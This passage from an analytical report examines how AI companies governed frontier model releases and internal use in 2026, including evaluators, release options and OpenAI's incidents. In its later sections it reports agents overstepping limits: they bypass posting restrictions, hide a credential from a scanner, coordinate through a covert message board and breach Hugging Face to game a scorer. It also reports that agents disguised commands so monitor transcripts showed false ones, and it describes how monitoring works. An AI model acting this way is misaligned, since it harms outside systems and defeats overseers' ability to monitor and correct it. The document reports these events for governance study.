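METR had already started reviewing Anthropic's reports by then. In March, METR (2026) published its review of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had given METR an unredacted copy and other material, and METR reviewed both the argument and the public version's redactions. Its second review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), came out in May and covered the part of the February Risk Report on the danger of models automating AI research. METR found no problem with how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but pointed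 out that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, and that this could add to the threat. It also recommended that Anthropic survey more of its staff about how they use models, and give them more fine-grained answer options.

In both cases METR wrote two reviews, one of the original report and one that took account of Anthropic's revisions, which made real changes to the text. But the reviews came too late to affect the release. Opus 4.6 was already out when Anthropic published its sabotage report in February, and METR's review followed a month later. A request from the Trust while Anthropic was still drafting the report could lead to an earlier review.

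A reviewer who works from documents has trouble noticing what the company has left out, but an evaluator inside the company is more likely to spot it.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. Accenture would fail that test, however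 good its staff are, because it has other business with Anthropic, and losing that business over a harsh report could cost it much more than losing the evaluation contract.

METR's arrangement, which Anthropic announced in October, is more convincing. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it may ask them to remove customer data, legally privileged material, details of model architecture and other narrowly defined information. METR can tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes METR as the only evaluator so far in the highest of three tiers, which leaves Accenture's position unclear. Evaluators in the middle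 tier may also publish without approval, but those in the lowest, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission.

Security practitioners disagreed about how much six people could achieve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says that the six cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic compares the arrangement to inspectors stationed in large banks, but Krell notes that banks get whole teams with decades of established practice. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both can be right, since a small team can find serious problems without ruling out others. METR reported that in March one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

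The first public result came in November, when METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The researchers believed that much of the speedup came from help from AI.

METR's estimate is closely related to one of Anthropic's own thresholds, which concerns AI doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capability. It does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the threshold uses progress from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, while METR compared one year with the one before, looked at a narrower set of tasks, and attributed only part of the gain to AI. But outsiders can compare the estimate with the company's own judgement, and they would be unlikely to get such a figure by testing a finished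 model.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Under the agreements it signed on 16 November, each of the four organisations has a defined task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, to check whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and hopes to agree on a broader test of the monitoring.
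- Transluce, which studies AI behaviour, has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse training runs mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi thinks all of this is useful but well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to Slack, can talk only to certain staff, and will not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment, and wanted to analyse internal incidents. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It does hope to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, when it would also see how test results inform release decisions. For the governance of deployment, that may turn out to be the most valuable part of the plan.

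The agreements also followed a dispute over contact with evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But an embedded evaluator depends on staff who are willing to talk, and Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to do so. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. OpenAI could give its staff a similar written assurance.

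### The US government's part in June 2026

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme to give the US government early access to frontier models. Developers may offer the government a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Officials want to find threats such as cyberattacks and military misuse before a model spreads. OpenAI released Astra slightly less than 30 days after its first warning about the model, so 30 days could be enough for a serious test if the government had the staff and tools ready on the first day.

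The government also used compulsory powers, ordering Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models on national security grounds. Anthropic then disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users, presumably because it could not quickly separate foreign nationals from everyone else. Both products use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is for the general public, while Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and was reportedly close to allowing Fable 5 as well. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials cared most about who was using it.

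On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI had already shown officials the model's capabilities and the release plans. Only a small group of vetted partners got access at first, and OpenAI gave the partners' details to the government. The company expected a wider release within weeks and said the process should not become permanent, because it would keep the model from developers, businesses and security professionals who could benefit from it.

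Altman accepted extensive safety testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." The distinction is reasonable because an official who chooses a model's customers, unlike someone who tests the model, decides which firms get a commercial advantage. The official could favour political allies or leave out foreign companies that need the model to defend themselves.

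The security argument is that testing and customer selection are hard to separate for a model that can carry out cyberattacks, because much of the danger depends on who gets the model first. Intelligence agencies may know things about a customer that OpenAI cannot find out, and may also know which important systems are still vulnerable and need time to be fixed. One compromise would be for the government to publish the conditions a customer must meet, and to object to particular customers for stated reasons, while the company chooses among those who qualify. OpenAI said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases.

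The order of 12 June is also an exception to the rule that outsiders can't stop anything. But the government used export controls, which don't depend on safety evaluation results. It is much harder for a company to prepare for an order whose trigger it doesn't know than for a test with a known pass mark. It is also harder to work out what it must fix before officials will lift the order.

### A standards body run by the companies

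Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body for AI safety without government oversight, and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body could be useful even without legal powers. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no settled standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding, and each evaluator now has to negotiate its terms with a company that can refuse. Common rules would make it harder for one company to deny evaluators the Slack access that another gives them.

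One objection is that the companies would be writing the rules for their own inspection. CNBC reports that critics have compared this to asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis. A standards body that depends on its members can publish a good rule on pre-release testing but may be unable to stop a member from launching without following it. The members are also competitors that all benefit from quick releases, so they could agree on standards that suit them all.

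Rosenbacke and colleagues offer some support for starting anyway. They point out that banking supervision also began by agreement among banks and only later became binding in law. They propose that AI companies first publish who holds each power, then sign contracts that give an outsider the power to stop a release, and eventually accept the same power in law. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei called for the legal version, with mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed evaluators, and a block on training or deploying models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities.

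A contract could take effect sooner. Heron's company could agree not to release the model until the evaluator has delivered its report, and to let the evaluator extend the wait by two weeks if it finds a specified problem, such as a reliable way past the biological safeguards. The contract would have to protect the evaluator's fee and access if it used this power, and prevent the company from cancelling mid-test. It should also require the company to tell the public if it ends the arrangement, because the evaluator would have little power to delay a release if the company could quietly dismiss it.

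## Choosing between full release, limited release and no release

Heron's company has its test scores, a Safeguards Report and perhaps an outside evaluator's findings, but it still has to choose the form of release. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) proposed releasing the model to vetted customers first, which is one of several options between selling it to everyone and not releasing it.

### Six forms of release

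The table starts with the form that is easiest to undo.

| Form | What it protects against | Main cost | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Misuse by outsiders | Lost revenue; defenders and researchers go without | Yes, it can release the model later |
| Trusted partners (a few named organisations) | Misuse by strangers | Smaller organisations go without | It can end access, but partners keep what they learned |
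| Vetted users for some functions (everyone else gets a restricted version) | Anonymous misuse in the riskiest fields | Vetting takes work, and filters block some legitimate requests | It can close the functions, but users keep any attack they have already built |
| Staged public access | Common faults that appear only in real use | Slower growth | It can stop adding users, or remove some |
| General access | Only what refusals, filters and monitoring catch | The most possible attackers, so the most monitoring | It can switch the model off, but customers may depend on it by then |
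| Open weights | Very little, since users can train the refusals away | The developer loses its filters, monitoring and account bans | No |

The last column is mostly about access, since switching a model off can't take back the answers it has already given. A company should therefore estimate how much harm could happen before it noticed a problem, as well as how quickly it could cut users off.

Staged access reveals common faults well but rare ones poorly. Suppose a fault in Heron affects one user in 10,000. If the company starts with 1,000 users, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of them will encounter it. The company would need about 30,000 users for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The early users must also resemble the later ones, because a month of use without incident by vetted hospitals is poor evidence about what anonymous users will try.

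### Partners first

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The usual argument for limited release comes from cybersecurity, where a model that helps defenders find flaws can also help attackers. If defenders get the model first, they can repair their systems before attackers have anything comparable. This head start ends when another company releases a similar model with weaker controls, so it matters how many defenders get access before then.

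Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Adding partners protects more systems but makes a leak more likely. If each partner has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting an outsider use the model, the chance that at least one of 50 partners does so in a given year is about 40 per cent. With 200 partners, it is about 87 per cent. Past a certain size, a partner release needs much the same monitoring as a public one.

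Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it introduced the model on 1 October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to the model's safety and security on 13 October. By 18 November, Google had replaced Argon with another model. Even a two-week restriction would cover more than a quarter of a seven-week commercial life, making caution more expensive than for a product that sells for years.

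### Why open weights need a different test

Anyone can retrain a model once its weights are public, so testers have to fine-tune it before release, as a capable attacker would, and measure the result. This means adding skills, for instance by training the model on attack code, as well as removing its refusals.

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to stop refusing requests, then trained it further on biology and cyberattack tasks. The altered copy still fell short of OpenAI's threshold for High capability in both areas, and the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed that finding before the release. OpenAI also compared the copy with existing open-weight models and judged that it might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available.

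This was much better evidence than a test of the original model, since few attackers could train a model as well as OpenAI can. But attackers have as long as they like, and training methods improve. If someone finds a better method in 2027, OpenAI can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. A company publishing weights should probably want a larger safety margin than for a model it runs on its own computers.

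Fine-tuning also matters for hosted models if customers can fine-tune them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company's new Preparedness Framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Under the framework, OpenAI still expects testers to fine-tune any model whose weights it plans to publish.

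### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, which could cause trouble. Suppose a customer asks Heron to repair a program, and the repair needs a file that Heron has no permission to open. A lazy model stops. A persistent one looks for another repair, as the customer wants, or misuses a colleague's password that it found in a log. Training that rewards a model for finishing the job can encourage both kinds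 of persistence. Poor reporting makes this worse, because the customer may never learn about the password.

Jain's explanation didn't refer to any capability threshold. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra fell short because of what it tended to do, and the framework sets no minimum standard for staying within scope. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far short the model fell. They also can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI began selling about seven weeks later, had to pass the same test.

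The Associated Press (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns that led to the delay. If so, the decision is a rare public example of staff objections changing a release.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described three delays in an essay:

- Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which are models that scan traffic for dangerous requests and answers.
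- It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
- It had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January.

Some press reports conflated these. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei on the first two but applies the six weeks to the release. Scripps News distinguishes them and makes clear that the six weeks apply to pretraining. The release pause ends when the classifiers are good enough.

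Amodei attributed the release pause to classifiers that were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Under OpenAI's procedure, the safeguards would be found insufficient. This also explains why the pause covers general release, since classifiers matter most when anyone can open an account. A company with weak classifiers might still reasonably give a model to a few organisations it knows well.

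Tying the pause to a condition is better than setting a date, because a date can arrive before the work is finished. But outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic has met its condition unless they know what score the classifiers must reach. How much the pause covers also depends on what counts as a new frontier model. Scripps News notes that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to its most capable ones, Mythos and Fable.

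### Google's grounds for releasing Gemini 4 Neon

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, between the OpenAI and Anthropic announcements. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a frontier-level model for coding and analysis at a lower cost. Developers, businesses and paying subscribers could use it as the rollout reached them. Financial Express reported in *Google Gemini 4 Neon Launched* that Google planned to give a version for cybersecurity work only to "trusted defenders", through its Fairwind Programme. Google therefore combined general access with vetting for the riskiest functions, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-6 Astra.

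Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* gives Google's safety grounds for the release. Google said Neon kept the protections against severe misuse and prompt injection found in Gemini 4 Carbon, its model for the hardest projects. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a web page or document so that a model reading it follows them. Google also reported that Neon passed 99.2 per cent of an internal test of whether AI agents are honest.

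Reusing Carbon's protections is reasonable if Neon can't do more harm than Carbon. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, considered Neon's gain over Carbon small, which supports Google's argument for general use. The argument is weaker in cybersecurity, because Google claimed that the cyber version set new highs on several tests of finding flaws and testing exploits. Restricting that version was therefore the right response, though it protects the public only if the general version can't easily do the same work.

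The honesty score is relevant to how GPT-6.1 Astra reported on its work, which was one of the faults that stopped it. A pass rate of 99.2 per cent still means eight failures in every thousand tests. OpenAI and Google use different internal tests, so nobody outside can say whether Neon or GPT-6.1 Astra would have met the other company's standard. Neither of Google's grounds shows whether Neon had reached a dangerous capability threshold.

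The timing alone does not show that Google was less careful. OpenAI and Anthropic held models back because they had found faults in their own models and filters, and Google may not have had the same faults. But Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, and a company that delays a release has to expect its competitors to keep selling.

### OpenAI's rule for when a rival moves first

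Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to respond to such competition by lowering its own requirements after a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully add to the overall risk, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's.

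Suppose 1,000 people seriously want help with a weapon, and all try the rival's model first. Its safeguards stop half, so 500 get help and the other 500 try Heron.

| Share of attempts that get past Heron's safeguards | Extra successes through Heron | Total successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 505 |
| 10% | 50 | 550 |
| 40% | 200 | 700 |

Even at 40 per cent, Heron would be more protective than the rival, so the third condition would allow a very large reduction in safeguards. The main limit therefore has to come from the condition on overall risk, which depends on the word "meaningfully". Going from 1 to 10 per cent raises the total by about 9 per cent, and the clause does not specify whether that is too much. The example also assumes that the two models are equally helpful. If Heron gives better advice, someone who has already had the rival's help may still gain a lot from Heron, and the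 rival's weak safeguards would do little to justify weakening Heron's.

Critics attacked the clause as soon as it appeared in April 2025. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up." Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause showed that none of the company's safety promises were fixed. The clause does not let OpenAI be less careful than its least careful rival, but it does let that rival set the minimum standard.

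The clause still has some merit. If a dangerous capability is freely available elsewhere, strict limits on Heron mostly inconvenience honest users. Having to announce a reduction in safeguards also exposes a company to a reputational risk that it could avoid by quietly reinterpreting its rules.

### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in February 2026, with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), credits the old policy with successes. That policy had pushed the company to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months.

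Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly failed. The thresholds proved more ambiguous than expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty about the risk made it hard to persuade others to act.

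Governments had shifted their focus towards competitiveness and growth, and federal policy had made little progress on safety. Anthropic could not count on a law requiring its rivals to follow the same rules.

The most difficult requirements were still to come. Anthropic cites a report on protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND. The report's highest security level is meant to stop priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND judged this level "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. A company bound to meet such a standard alone might have to stop indefinitely while everyone else continued. Anthropic considered defining its future safety levels loosely enough to comply with, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

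The organisation separated the protections it intends to provide on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals and will grade its own progress towards them.

Critics in the AI safety community replied that Anthropic had broken a promise. Employees had described the old policy as tying the company to the mast, and some people had relied on it when they chose where to work or whom to support. People expected Anthropic to adjust the list of safeguards as it learned more, but removing the commitment to pause left the list without its force. Critics also argued that the commitment had never meant much if the company could rewrite it whenever it became expensive. On this view, Anthropic would only ever have paused if its leaders thought it was a good idea, and those leaders had a great deal of money at stake.

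They also objected to the political argument, saying that Anthropic treated weak public support for a slowdown as something it had to accept, although its chief executive is one of the people best placed to change public opinion. If competition was forcing the company to give up a safety rule, they wanted it to campaign openly for a pause that covered everyone.

Defenders of the change answered that nobody should expect the first version of a new kind of policy to last unchanged. They pointed out that early proposals for if-then commitments had included escape clauses for when careless rivals caught up. They also feared that demanding more than the public would support could set back achievable rules.

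Anthropic's point about ambiguous thresholds is a weak argument for removing the pause. If a company can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it can assume that it has, as Anthropic says it did. The argument about impossible safeguards is stronger, because a company that had to pause alone indefinitely was always likely to rewrite the rule. But that also supports the critics' complaint. If Anthropic was unlikely to keep the promise once doing so became a serious burden, it should have told the people relying on it.

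The release pause in November shows that Anthropic can still hold models back without the old rule, but not what it would do if the delay had to last two years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of how Amodei would discover this and then stop. A written trigger would help answer this objection, and the old policy was an attempt at one.

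### The costs of holding back

A delay loses a company sales, but the damage to its competitive position may matter more. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that six weeks is "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

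Investors did not seem to mind the delays. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, less than two weeks after the company went public. One day's trading is weak evidence, since prices move for many reasons and the delays were short, but it is at least one counterexample to the belief that markets will punish any pause.

Withholding a model also harms the people who would have used it. A hospital's security team, for example, can't use it to find flaws in the hospital's own network, while attackers may have another company's model that is nearly as good. This is a serious objection to a long delay over possible misuse, and a partner release answers it only for the organisations included. The objection applies much less to the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, because a security team that gave its passwords to a model that tends to exceed its authority would add a risk to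 the network it was trying to protect.

Withholding a model from release also does less for safety than it appears to, because the developer's own staff and systems may still use it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's internal testing. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wants a model to be safe in its own tests and in users' hands. Anthropic paused releases and also restricted its staff's use of a frontier model. Internal models have wider permissions. They can also help build their successors, so Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before new models do that work. If the SAG recommends against releasing Heron, it should specify in the same document who inside the company may still run it, and with what access.

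## Approving and watching a model's use inside the company

By the time the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads Heron's reports, the model may have been in use inside the company for months. Engineers use it to write code, testers run copies that never refuse requests, and agents (copies of the model that carry out tasks with software tools) run overnight. A review before public release can't prevent harm that this internal use has already caused. If the company doesn't plan to release the model, the review may never happen.

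Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how an employee could use an unrestricted copy of a model for a cyberattack, or an outsider could break in and do the same. The model could also interfere with the company's research by altering results or steering researchers away from useful ideas. That risk grows as models write more of the code behind their successors. OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power used for writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months.

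### What the rules covered before July 2026

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of Critical models "irrespective of deployment plans", so the duty applies even if a model stays in-house. The duties for High models mostly begin with release or, for cyber capability, with large-scale internal use. A model that was below Critical, or not yet classified, could therefore have much less protection while only a few researchers used it.

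OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 was also cautious about internal use. It applies the company's risk assessment to externally deployed models, but only "in some cases" to internal ones, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. Anthropic's Risk Reports had covered some internal models since February, but publishing an analysis of a model doesn't stop the company from using it.

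### A model that OpenAI paused and restored

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The model could work alone for very long periods, and the company let staff use it in a limited, monitored way. On 20 July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused this use after the model did things that earlier tests had not covered.

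In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack. The public instructions for the task asked for a post on the code-sharing site GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and posted there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cite it. In another case, the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. Earlier models had stopped when they met such obstacles.

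OpenAI built new tests from these failures and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because steps that look harmless can add up to something nobody would have approved. When staff replayed situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged every case they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to get into other employees' machines without a good reason, which another reviewer might have rated as more severe. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

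This is roughly how approval of internal use should work, with limited access, monitoring, and a restart that depends on new evidence. But the handling of alerts seems weak, because when the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether the alarm was false and the model may continue. A user with a deadline has an incentive to decide that it was false, so serious alerts should probably go to someone else.

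### The Hugging Face incident as a failure of governance

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that few of its staff used. A rule requiring approval before public release would never have applied to it. Requiring approval before wider staff use would probably not have helped either, because the breach happened during a security evaluation, the kind of test companies run to decide whether to approve a model.

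The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August 2026. The "message board" was an improvised channel that agents used to exchange notes, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. The first request appeared there on 12 May.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | No stop mentioned in OpenAI's account |
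| 27 June | An alert led responders to a security evaluation whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found an intruder's administrator account on a shared software service | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | – | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity | Began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
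| 20 July | Evidence linking the agents to the breach that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July | Informed Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |
| 23–29 July | One more copy from the same model family, found after the main shutdown | Shut down the whole family and locked away its weights |

The on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, and two weeks later, between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the staff had stopped the evaluation, OpenAI would have lost one test run.

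Part of the problem was that information did not reach the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders knew about it on 27 June. Yet when the service failed in early July, those leaders did not realise that the board existed or what the agents' messages meant. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Hindsight is a fair excuse for the lack of response in May, when the traffic could have looked like a curiosity, but a much weaker one for 27 June, when responders had already connected the activity to a particular run.

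The restart on 7 July may be the most instructive decision. Engineers had closed the paths the agents used and reported the flaw to the software's developer, so they had good reason to think the known flaw was fixed. But the agents had searched for a flaw, and fixing the one they found did not stop them from searching for another. They were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July (UTC). OpenAI's account gives the date of the restart but does not identify who approved it. The company has since promised to clarify who may pause such work, isolate systems and approve their return, which suggests that this was unclear at the time.

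The agents had a reason to keep looking, because no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks and some of those may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that the model's attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased during one of its training runs, because they sometimes earned it a reward. Before approving a test of a persistent model, a company should therefore check whether the model can finish the tasks honestly, both for the quality of the test and, in a case like this, for safety.

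Even after OpenAI understood the problem, it needed time to find every copy of the model. It reported that it had shut down all work with the model family by 23 July, then found another version on 29 July. A company can stop a model quickly only if it keeps a current list of where the model is running and who started it.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. Many took part despite recognising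 that the attack was outside their assignment.

The investigators confirmed much less about how OpenAI had behaved. OpenAI limited their scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later. The signals in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. The three investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and did not check the claims in it. So the table above, which matters most for judging the governance, relies almost entirely on OpenAI's own account.

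The investigators nevertheless had unusually good access. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then let them return twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. They read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' original reasoning, using AI for most of the reading. OpenAI also gave METR roughly $400,000 worth of free model use for the work. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, but the investigators could tell readers whether an important redaction remained unexplained. They admitted that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their wording, but they stand by their conclusions.

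In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands so that the record showed different ones. All the examples were small, but a monitor that read only the transcript would have seen the false version. A company's monitor therefore also needs logs that the agent cannot change.

### The rules of August 2026

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and was holding back its largest planned run. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

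Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also acted because it suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level, and the framework's rule on development gave it grounds to do so before any release.

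OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any code a model writes. It has also designed its networks so that breaking into one workload or service should not be enough to reach the internet. The strictest rules apply to Astra and to cybersecurity work, but a significant number of those workloads still needed better environments in August.

OpenAI has also expanded what it monitors. It previously concentrated on its internal coding agents and frontier training runs, assuming these were the riskiest. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, and for Astra it monitors every use with tools.

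Suppose a copy of Heron tries to leave its sandbox at 2:00 a.m., and the first detectors pick up the attempt at 2:10. Under its rule, OpenAI would aim to issue an alert by 2:40. An alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams, which then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity at 3:10, 70 minutes after the attempt. In practice, detection could take much longer than ten minutes. Both 30-minute periods are upper limits, and staff responded far faster to the escape in September, when a person was reading the alert within 18 minutes.

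The most important change in the August rule is that staff must show an alert is a false alarm before a run can continue. On 27 June, the run continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to explain a message board between isolated agents as harmless, which would have been hard to do in half an hour. The rule still relies on staff doing what the company expects of them, even in the middle of the night. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it was working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

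### What 20 per cent costs

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to "the inference compute being monitored", which is the compute used to run the model to produce answers and actions. Reinforcement learning uses inference to generate attempts at a task, but it also uses compute to update the model's weights based on the results, so the monitoring adds less than 20 per cent to the compute for a whole training run.

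Take a run of 10 million chip-hours, of which 7 million go on generating attempts and 3 million on updates (the split is invented, and varies between runs). The monitoring costs

0.20 × 7 million = 1.4 million chip-hours,

or 14 per cent of the run. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $2.8 million on top of $20 million. If the company has 10,000 chips and uses the same ones for monitoring, the run takes 47.5 days instead of 41.7. So the delay is a little under six days, which a company in a close race may mind more than the money.

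False alarms add to the compute that monitoring uses. A pause that stops all 10,000 chips for four hours wastes 40,000 chip-hours, and 35 such pauses waste as much compute as all the monitoring uses. The company can reduce this waste by pausing only the affected part of a run. Making the detectors less sensitive would save even more compute but would defeat the purpose of monitoring, so whoever sets the sensitivity should not also be responsible for finishing the run on time.

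OpenAI told The Register that it would not pass the cost of its new safety monitoring on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its computing it monitors, so outsiders can't work out the total cost.

### Safety cases before training continues

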